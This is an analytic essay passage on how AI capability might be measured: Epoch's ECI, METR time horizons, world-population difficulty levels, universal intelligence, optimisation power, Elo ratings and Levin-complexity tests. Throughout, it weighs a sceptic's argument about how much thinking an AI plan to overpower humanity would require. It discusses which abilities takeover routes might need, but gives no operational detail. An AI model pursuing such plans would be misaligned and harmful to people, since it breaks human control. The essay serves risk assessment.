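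The first two rows come from Epoch, and the third follows from the item response formula. A model at 167 scores close to the maximum on ARC-AGI, so Epoch needs harder benchmarks to distinguish it from a model at 180.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* likens the ECI to an IQ test, but an ECI score isn't a rank in a population, so it avoids the worst problem with an IQ of 800. A model's score can keep rising for as long as somebody can write harder tests. Epoch also intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and if it succeeds, the ECI is an interval scale. But its zero is as arbitrary as that of IQ. Epoch could have given its two reference models scores of 30 and 50 without changing any prediction, so the sceptic can't multiply ECI points by years either.

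Epoch AI notes that the index reflects how hard tasks are for AI models, not for people, so a puzzle that any child can solve counts as very difficult if most models fail it. The score also depends on which benchmarks are included, and abilities that no benchmark tests don't affect it. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters by calculating separate scores for areas such as mathematics and software engineering. The index's origin is not entirely independent of the companies it ranks, since Google DeepMind funded the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and DeepMind researchers helped write it. Epoch has full control of the index itself.

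### Many abilities and no ladder

Some critics think it is a mistake to give intelligence a single score. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to picturing intelligence as a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, humans above them and superintelligence at the top. He argues that if this ladder existed, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, which nobody can do. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human, but it is worse than us at most other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that AIs will think differently from people without being above them.

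That conclusion doesn't follow, because a mind that is better than another at everything can be ranked above it without a common scale. A superintelligence would be far ahead of people on virtually every cognitive task, so it would rank higher however one weighed the tasks.

Kelly argues that no such mind will exist, citing an engineer's rule that you can't optimise everything at once. He says general-purpose machines always perform worse than specialised ones. The factor analyses are evidence against a strong version of this rule. If trade-offs dominated, models better at mathematics would tend to be worse at law or history, but Ilić and Gignac found only positive correlations. The rule may hold for a fixed budget, but developers have been increasing their budgets.

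The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful version of the case in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them against each other, so any overall score depends on the weights chosen. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in planning, while model B scores 55 in both. With equal weights, A averages 60 and B averages 55. If planning counts double, A's average falls to 50 and B's stays at 55.

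The choice of weights matters less when abilities are strongly correlated across models. If models that are good at mathematics are nearly always good at planning, few pairs look like A and B, and most sensible weightings produce much the same ranking. This is why the ECI works reasonably well for comparing AI models with each other. It doesn't help us compare an AI with a person, because the correlations describe only how models differ from one another. They don't show whether each model is about as good at one task as at another. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on counting than on law, the two tests would correlate perfectly, and a factor analysis would find a perfect general factor despite the gap.

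Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of mind a *strange intelligence*, one that combines superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns that people don't expect. The July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, contains a current example. It reports signs that AI is finding security flaws in software at scale, which is difficult even for experts. The issue also introduces EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems get better at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. They struggle to improve this way, although people learn from their mistakes in games for fun.

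The board game example supports only limited conclusions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that nobody takes people's susceptibility to optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but the mistake alone reveals little about its other abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also endorse the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard.

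Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, agree that intelligence isn't one quantity. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book on the subject, they accept that more hardware won't always make an AI smarter and that greater intelligence won't always bring greater power. But they argue that this doesn't make anyone safer, because animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, and humans still have overwhelming power over chimpanzees. They say a similar gap could open between AI and humans, however complicated intelligence turns out to be.

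This is a good answer to Kelly. His squirrels are better than us at remembering where acorns are, but that doesn't protect them from us. However, the comparison with chimpanzees is a single case, in which humans are ahead in nearly every ability that gives a species control over its surroundings. It doesn't show what happens when a system is far ahead in some of those abilities and behind in others, which is the situation Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect to last.

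### Intelligence-years for an uneven mind

If a machine has a profile of abilities rather than a single level of intelligence, we can still count its intelligence-years, because every copy of a model has the same profile. But if an AI is superb at programming and poor at learning from experience, the number of expert-years that one of its years equals depends on the job.

A labour requirement therefore has to list the amount of each kind of work, like the estimate for building a house. A house might take 500 hours of carpentry and 200 hours of electrical work, and 700 hours of carpentry would not finish it. Suppose that a project takes 1,000 expert-years of programming and 1,000 expert-years of learning by trial and error. In one year, one copy of an AI does as much programming as 100 experts, but only a tenth as much learning as one expert. The copy would need 10 years for the programming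 and 10,000 years for the learning. Someone who measured its ability only by its average across the two, about 50 expert-years per year, would estimate 40 years for the whole project.

The single figure can also understate what the machine can do. If all 2,000 expert-years were programming, the same copy would finish in 20 years, half the sceptic's estimate. A low overall score is therefore weak evidence of safety, because a given route to catastrophe may not require the abilities in which the machine scores poorly.

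Running more copies of an AI can make up for slowness if the work divides well. A hundred thousand copies would finish the mixed project in about five weeks. But more copies don't help with something the AI can't do at all. A sceptic could therefore make a better argument by naming one ability that every route to catastrophe requires and that AI systems lack, rather than claiming that a catastrophe takes an enormous total amount of thinking. Learning from experience is a plausible candidate, since a plan to overpower humanity would probably not work exactly as first written.

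Such an argument would not need a unit of general intelligence, but it would be fragile. A system that lacks an ability might get it from another AI or pay a person who has it, and the next model might have the ability itself. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) want evaluators to publish profiles of AI systems as well as rankings. They also insist that each profile have a version and that evaluators keep monitoring the system, because its behaviour can change.

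## Measuring machines against human performance

A profile of an AI's abilities needs a unit for each ability, and human performance can supply one without IQ. Researchers have built two such scales, one based on how few people can do a task and the other on how long a skilled person takes to do it.

### The share of people who would succeed

Claims that an AI has reached "human level" depend on which humans took the test. Researchers often compare models with students or online workers because these groups are easy to recruit, but a model that beats one group may lose to another. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing models with the whole world population.

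A language model, an AI that reads and writes text, first rates each question on 18 kinds of demand. These include logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, attention, understanding other people's minds and five areas of knowledge. The model follows published rules called ADeLe, which describe each level of each demand from 0 to "5+". A question about contract law might rate 4 for applied knowledge and 0 for spatial reasoning.

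The researchers then estimate p, the share of all living people who would answer the question correctly. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so they begin with results from narrower groups.

| Test | Who took it | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS | Pupils aged about 9 to 14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR | Two large international groups, average age about 25, and two small ones | 25 |
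| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults, mostly aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

In one PISA question, pupils use a formula linking the length of a man's pace to his steps per minute to work out his walking speed. 19% of the 15-year-olds got it right. The researchers give a language model the question, the 19% figure and a description of the pupils, and ask it to estimate what percentage of the world's population would succeed. They tell it to allow for differences in age, health and access to education, and for what people forget after leaving school. If the estimate is 10%, p is 0.1.

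The last step converts p into a level:

L = −log_B(p)

The base B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of 10, the walking question is at level 1. A question that one person in 1,000 would answer correctly is at level 3, because 1,000 is 10 × 10 × 10. The table is based on a world population of 8.2 billion and includes the IQ that would be equally rare.

| Level (base 10) | Share who would succeed | People alive who would succeed | Equally rare IQ |
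|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 820 million | 119 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | 146 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | 164 |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 8 | 190 |
| 9.9 | 1 in 8.2 billion | 1 | 195 |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | probably none | 206 |

The world-population scale ends near level 9.9, above which we would expect fewer than one living person to succeed. IQ reaches its limit at the same rarity because both scales rank performance by how few people can match it. The world-population scale still has advantages over IQ, because it doesn't assume a bell curve and has a separate level for each kind of demand.

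Romero and colleagues treat the levels as a ratio scale, which the sceptic's multiplication requires. Level 0 does have a fixed meaning, that everyone would succeed. But doubling a level only squares the rarity, for example from one person in 100 to one in 10,000. That doesn't mean a mind at level 4 does twice as much thinking in a year as a mind at level 2, so we can't multiply levels by years.

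### How good the estimates are

The researchers tested the language models on a problem with a known answer. They gave a model the success rate of a subgroup on a question, such as the women or the pupils of one country, and asked it to predict the success rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points when assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

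On TIMSS, their average error was 12 to 16 points, against 13 for the simple assumption. Their predictions correlated with the true rates at only 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the subgroups' own rates, so using a language model seems to have made the ranking of questions worse. The correlation was about 0.59 in a cluster of countries that includes the United States, England and Australia, but close to zero in one that includes Singapore, Egypt and Indonesia. Most people live outside the English-speaking world, so this is a serious weakness in a method for estimating how the whole world would do.

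Small errors also matter much more for hard questions. If 0.1% of people would answer a question correctly and the model estimates 3.1%, it is wrong by only three percentage points, but the question drops from level 3 to level 1.5.

Romero and colleagues then checked whether each step in the ADeLe rules matches a tenfold fall in p. For each kind of demand, they selected the questions on which that demand was at least as high as any other, and fitted a line to the average estimated difficulty at each level. The slope of the line gives the base. The last column below shows the base raised to the fourth power, because there are four steps from level 1 to level 5.

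| Demand | Calibrated base | How many times rarer success is at level 5 than at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes a person) | 32 | 1 million |
| Attention | 17 | 87,000 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 2,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670 |
| Forming new concepts | 3.2 | 100 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 9 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 7 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5 |

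An AI at level 5 in both knowledge and comprehension isn't equally far ahead of people in both. After allowing for the different bases, the researchers conclude that current AI stands higher relative to people in knowledge than in its other abilities.

The lowest bases are hard to believe. It seems unlikely that only 2.5 times as many people can solve the easy spatial problems as the hardest ones. The researchers used only questions that make sense without pictures, which is an odd way to test spatial reasoning. Many questions were also multiple-choice. If a question has four options, a quarter of people will get it right by guessing, so with a base of 10 it cannot exceed level 0.6. For understanding other people's minds, the line sloped the wrong way, which Romero and colleagues attribute to a shortage of examples at levels 3 and 4.

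The evidence for the scale therefore ends well before level 9.9. If 168,415 people tried a level 5 question, which one in 100,000 could answer, we would expect only one or two correct answers. The ADeLe rules also stop distinguishing between levels at level 5.

### How long a skilled person takes

The other scale rates tasks only by how long they take people. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI has a 50% *time horizon* of two hours if it has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

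METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates by experts or times from its own quality checks. It then runs the AI six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

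P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Its 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong. Those figures imply that k is about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. For a 99% chance, the task would have to take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

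A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR finds that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

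### The latest values and the 16-hour limit

The first four figures below are METR's estimates, as reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). GPT-5's figure is higher than the earlier estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes because METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons with a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
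| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | about 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the AI usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. If the AI completes nearly all the long tasks too, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks tested, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move that point a long way. This was already a problem for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for that model runs from 5 to 66 hours.

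In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that the alarm over models outgrowing METR's test was misplaced. He calls the test's 50% success threshold a low bar and points out that the tasks would still be hard enough if METR required 80% or 95%. A higher bar matters when any failed step would ruin a plan. If such a plan has ten steps, an AI that succeeds at each step half the time completes it about once in a thousand attempts, and one that succeeds 80% of the time completes it about once in nine. But a 50% chance can be enough when a failure does little harm, because the AI can try again.

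METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Before the update, One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* mentioned studies suggesting that the true length could be 17 weeks or more. Those studies may have used different tasks, but the gap is a reason to distrust extrapolations past the longest task that anyone has timed.

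### What a longer time horizon means

Time has a true zero, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one, but it isn't necessarily twice as difficult for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs than two-minute ones, but that difficulty rose steadily again above 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

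The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. A time horizon of 12 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and accounting for them raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time is much more certain, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

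Time horizons also tend to overstate an AI's ability, because METR's professionals are new to each task. Someone who already knew the project would usually finish sooner, so a time horizon of a week doesn't mean that an AI can do what an experienced employee does in a week.

The most important objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI poses an existential risk. He complains that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic in several ways, most of which METR acknowledges. A computer can score every answer, no other people or AIs are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. A plan to overpower humanity would differ in all these ways, since people would try to stop it and might not allow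 a second attempt.

Evidence from messier work supports part of this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI in METR's November update, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. He finds that the time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

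Witkin's conclusion still goes too far. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, which could matter in an attack, and an increase from four minutes to a working week is huge even on tidy tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer. Time horizons there also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

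### A system better than every human

An AI could outperform every human while reaching only a modest level on the world-population scale, because the levels apply to individual questions and different people can answer different questions. Suppose one person in 1,000 can answer a hard question about chemistry, and one in 1,000 can answer a hard question about Roman law. Very few people can answer both. An AI that reliably answered every level 3 question in every field would know more than any living person, although about eight million people could answer any given question.

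The scale is much less useful for an AI that can do things no human can. All questions that no human can answer fall somewhere above 9.9. A language model could still estimate that, say, one person in a trillion would answer a question correctly, but no one could check the estimate.

The size of the population does not limit the time horizon in this way, because a task can take a skilled person a day, a year or a whole career. The measure's weakness is that it compares the AI with a competent professional rather than the best one. An AI that completed 60% of tasks at every length would have an infinite 50% time horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50%, yet a good engineer might complete more of the same tasks. An AI that completed all of them would also have an infinite time horizon, whether it was slightly or vastly better than the engineer. The measure also cannot include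 problems that no person can solve, because they have no human completion time.

Measuring very long time horizons is also slow. Timing people on a year-long task takes a year, and if AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold in that time. METR can't avoid this by joining short tasks together, because it counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The same distinction matters when adding up intelligence-years.

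Large historical projects might extend the comparison beyond what one person can do. Genewein and colleagues already define their threshold for superintelligence by comparison with a large team. The Apollo programme, for example, took about eight years to put people on the Moon, but it happened only once, so there is no average time to use. A modern AI has also been trained on the engineers' reports, which makes its task much easier than theirs was.

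## Measuring intelligence without a human yardstick

A scale that extends beyond the best humans needs a unit that isn't based on human performance. Theorists have tried units based on the length of computer programs, the rarity of outcomes and the odds of winning a contest.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that responds to them with observations and a numerical reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar whenever it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

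Their formula adds up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. K is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

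Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A generalist that earns 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in them scores 0.128, while a specialist that earns nothing in the first two and a perfect 1 in the third scores 0.001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect a very low score for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They think a simple program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

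The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests also reward using it. If a question asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10, although 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification for the measure. Even if Occam's razor is a good guide to which explanation to believe, it doesn't follow that simple environments matter most.

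*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though nearly all environments are more complex than that. A single environment of 100 bits can add at most one part in 10^30 to the score. A program describing a drug company or a government would surely be much longer than 100 bits, so an agent could run either one brilliantly and barely raise its score.

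Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no general method can find K. To prove that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those may still be running, and Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore estimates the score by testing agents on a random sample of programs.

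A more serious problem is that K depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the *reference machine* that runs the programs. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe in one language may take 500 in another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much this matters by constructing a language that gives most of the weight to an environment where the agent must follow a certain policy, such as always pressing the same button, or never receive a reward again. An agent that only presses that button then scores close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to have the highest possible score under the original language, can score close to the minimum under the new one.

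The result doesn't mean that every ranking is equally good, because nobody would choose such a language in practice. But Leike and Hutter say there is still no agreed way to pick a natural one. They call the score "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped invent the measure.

Even with an agreed language, ratios of these scores would be hard to interpret. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a natural convention that gives an agent acting at random a score of 1/2. No agent can score above 1, so even the most intelligent agent possible would score at most twice as high as one acting at random.

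### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes measuring how unlikely a good result was. Take all the outcomes that could have happened, rank them by how much the agent wants them, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it got. Then

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. An outcome in the top one in a million counts as about 20. Bits from independent choices add up, so an agent that gets a 1-in-1,024 result in each of two unrelated matters has achieved 20 bits.

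A single result may just be luck. Someone who buys one of 14 million lottery tickets and wins scores almost 24 bits. Averaging over many attempts solves this problem, but it doesn't separate intelligence from effort. An agent that tries 1,024 options at random and keeps the best one will typically score about 10 bits, and each doubling of the tries adds about one more. Yudkowsky therefore suggests measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used.

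The rarity of a working plan doesn't determine how much thinking it takes to find one, which matters for the sceptic's claim about enormous amounts of thinking. Suppose only one in 2^40 plans for overpowering humanity would work (about one in a trillion), and checking a plan takes one minute. A random search would take about two million years on average. A mind whose hunches correctly rule out all but one in a million of the bad plans would achieve the same 40 bits in about two years.

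The number of bits also depends on which outcomes we count as possible. If we count every arrangement of the atoms on Earth's surface, almost none of them contains a living person. Human extinction would then score almost zero bits for an agent that wanted it, while keeping even one person alive would score a vast number for an agent that wanted that. If we count only the ways the next year might go without the agent, and humanity dies out in one in a million of them, causing extinction scores about 20 bits, but neither figure measures how difficult extinction would be to cause.

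### Elo ratings

Chess federations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised around 1960. In the usual version, the expected score of a player rated A against a player rated B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If we ignore draws, P is simply the chance of winning.

| Rating advantage | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
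| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The formula treats a game as a kind of raffle. Each player has a certain number of tickets, which we can call the player's strength, and a random draw decides the winner. A player with ten times as many tickets has odds of ten to one. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength)

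A player with a rating of 2,400 has a million tickets, and one with a rating of 2,800 has ten million. Adding 100 points to everybody's rating would not change any predictions, so the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Strength, measured in tickets, can be compared as a ratio, and a player who is twice as strong as another is rated about 120 Elo points higher. Rasch used the same model for test questions, with the question in place of the opponent.

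Elo ratings can continue past the best human because machines can play each other. If one program usually beats the world champion, a second usually beats the first, and a third usually beats the second, their ratings can keep rising even if no human could compete with the third. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The best chess programs are rated around 3,600 on some lists, but those ratings are based mostly on games between programs, so they aren't strictly comparable with Carlsen's.

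Measuring strength through a chain of opponents only works if strength against one carries over to the next. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that is normally far stronger than any professional, by using a trick that another program had discovered. No single rating for KataGo could predict both its usual dominance and that result.

Ratings also depend on how much room a game leaves for skill. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence would be rated no higher than a careful eight-year-old. An AI that is hundreds of Elo points ahead in chess may have a much smaller advantage in activities where luck matters more, or where people already perform close to the best possible level.

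### A test that a weaker model can set

The newest scale comes from Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, which appeared in October. It uses a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that the mathematician Leonid Levin introduced in 1973:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [program length in bits + log₂(running time)]

Kt is the smallest value among all programs that produce x. Suppose one such program is 30 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps. Its value is 40 bits, because the base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10. If another such program is 35 bits long but finishes in four steps, its value is 37 bits, and Kt is 37 unless some other program has a lower value.

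Levin chose this sum because it measures how hard a program is to find by trial and error. A search that tries all programs, giving more time to shorter ones, will find a program of length l and running time t within about 2^l × t steps, so each extra bit of Levin complexity doubles the search time. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because the search can stop any program that has run for too long.

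Hernández-Orallo replaces the programs with descriptions in English or something like computer code, and the computer with Qwen3-14B, a small language model. The length of a description is based on how improbable its words are according to that model, so a familiar phrase counts as shorter than an unusual one. Running time is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model generates while working out the answer.

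Every question is a sequence to continue. One begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday", cycling through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. After 13 terms, which include only four of the tastes, the AI has to give the next five. Qwen3-14B couldn't do it unaided, but succeeded with the hint "5 basic tastes". The hint contributed 31.6 bits to the question's difficulty and the model's 1,184 tokens of work added 10.2, for a total of 41.8 bits. The most common mistake among the models tested was to return to "sweet" instead of adding "umami".

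A weak model can write questions that stronger models fail, because it starts with the answer. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash invents a rule and follows it to produce a sequence, which is much easier than inferring the rule from the sequence. It then looks for rival rules that fit the same opening terms but continue differently. If a rival is about as simple as the original rule, the procedure shows more terms or rejects the question. Finally, Qwen3-14B must be able to continue the sequence from some description of it. Of 151 questions, 51 passed all the checks.

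A few bad questions still got through. One contained the start of "Mary had a little lamb", and the models continued the rhyme, which was reasonable but not the intended answer.

Twelve models attempted each question three times, and an attempt counted only if all five terms were correct.

| Difficulty in bits | Questions | Correct attempts, all twelve models | Correct attempts, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
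| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79 (95% confidence interval −0.87 to −0.67), which is impressive for a difficulty score that doesn't use the models' results. But much simpler measures did almost as well. Counting the characters in the lowest-scoring full description gave −0.70, and leaving running time out of the Levin formula gave −0.78. The results therefore support the idea that sequences with long rules are hard, but provide little evidence for Levin's particular formula.

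GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest of the twelve models tested, which didn't include GPT-6 Astra. According to a curve fitted to its results, its chance of success falls to one third at 190 bits, while the hardest question is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between the two a *supra-intelligence window*, where the test could still distinguish between stronger models. But the window contains only ten questions, with only one above 303 bits, so the test couldn't yet measure a stronger model precisely. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten on most of its attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

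The test is also narrow. One 303-bit question, which all twelve models failed, begins "red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71". The colours are those of snooker balls. To get the number for the nth term, you multiply n by the ball's point value, square the result, add up its digits, add n, reverse the digits and halve the result if it is even. A mind that could infer this from 60 terms would be extraordinary at finding hidden rules, but we would learn little about whether it could run a laboratory or deceive a security team. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the test contains only sequences and suggests small games as the next step.

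Some short rules are also much harder to guess than their length implies. Cryptographers design functions that are easy to compute but produce output that looks random. A sequence based on one of these functions could be described in a few words and still be too hard for anyone to solve. Such questions currently fail the checks because Qwen3-14B can't compute the functions, but they might pass with a stronger reference model.

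### Whether the bits form a ratio scale

Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. His curves imply about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from Anthropic. He presents these bits as a ratio scale, on which "twice as much" is meaningful. If he is right, GPT-5.6 Sol has about 1.8 times the ability of Haiku 4.5.

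He checks this by repeating the analysis with two other reference models. Two ratio scales for the same quantity should share a zero and differ only by a constant factor, as kilograms and pounds do. With Qwen3-8B as the reference, the twelve models' abilities were all about 1.46 times as high as with Qwen3-14B, and there was no clear sign of a shifted zero.

The choice of reference model still has a large effect on the measured difficulty of single questions. The sequence "yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5" gives the last three letters of each month's name in reverse, followed by the month's number. Qwen3-14B can continue it from the hint "Month names reversed", which makes the difficulty 50 bits. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model of similar size, needs the whole rule, which raises the difficulty to 128 bits. These differences mostly even out over many questions, so all three reference models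 rank the twelve test-takers in nearly the same order. Dependence on the reference machine is therefore much less damaging here than in Leike and Hutter's constructed cases.

A ratio scale requires abilities to be proportional, but proportionality doesn't prove that bits are the right unit. If we squared every ability, the results from the three reference models would still be proportional, but GPT-5.6 Sol would have 3.4 times the ability of Haiku 4.5 instead of 1.8 times. Hernández-Orallo describes the comparison as just an empirical check and leaves a fuller test for later.

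The best argument for bits is their theoretical meaning, since each one doubles the length of a blind search. But this makes them unsuitable for the sceptic's multiplication. The 73 bits between Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to a blind search about 10^22 times as long. GPT-5.6 Sol makes better guesses about which rules to consider, and obviously doesn't do 10^22 times as much computation. So we could call it 1.8 or 10^22 times as able, depending on whether we count bits or search steps, and we can't infer from either number how many copies of Haiku 4.5 could replace it. Elo has the same ambiguity, because a 400-point lead is also a tenfold advantage in strength.

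### Converting the units into IQ points or danger

To convert any of these units into IQ points, researchers would have to give the same people both tests and match the scores. This might work within the human range, although Hernández-Orallo's study didn't test any people. Above that range, there would be no human scores to match. If every 10 bits corresponded to 15 IQ points among people, we could extrapolate an IQ of several hundred for a machine at 500 bits, but that would only restate the 500 bits in a unit that no longer indicated a rank among people.

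Using these measures to estimate danger is even harder. Nobody has shown that a score on sequence problems predicts success at the things an attacker needs to do. Universal intelligence covers those things in principle, but gives complicated environments almost no weight. Optimisation power could describe a catastrophe after it happened, but to forecast one we would already need to know what the AI could achieve.

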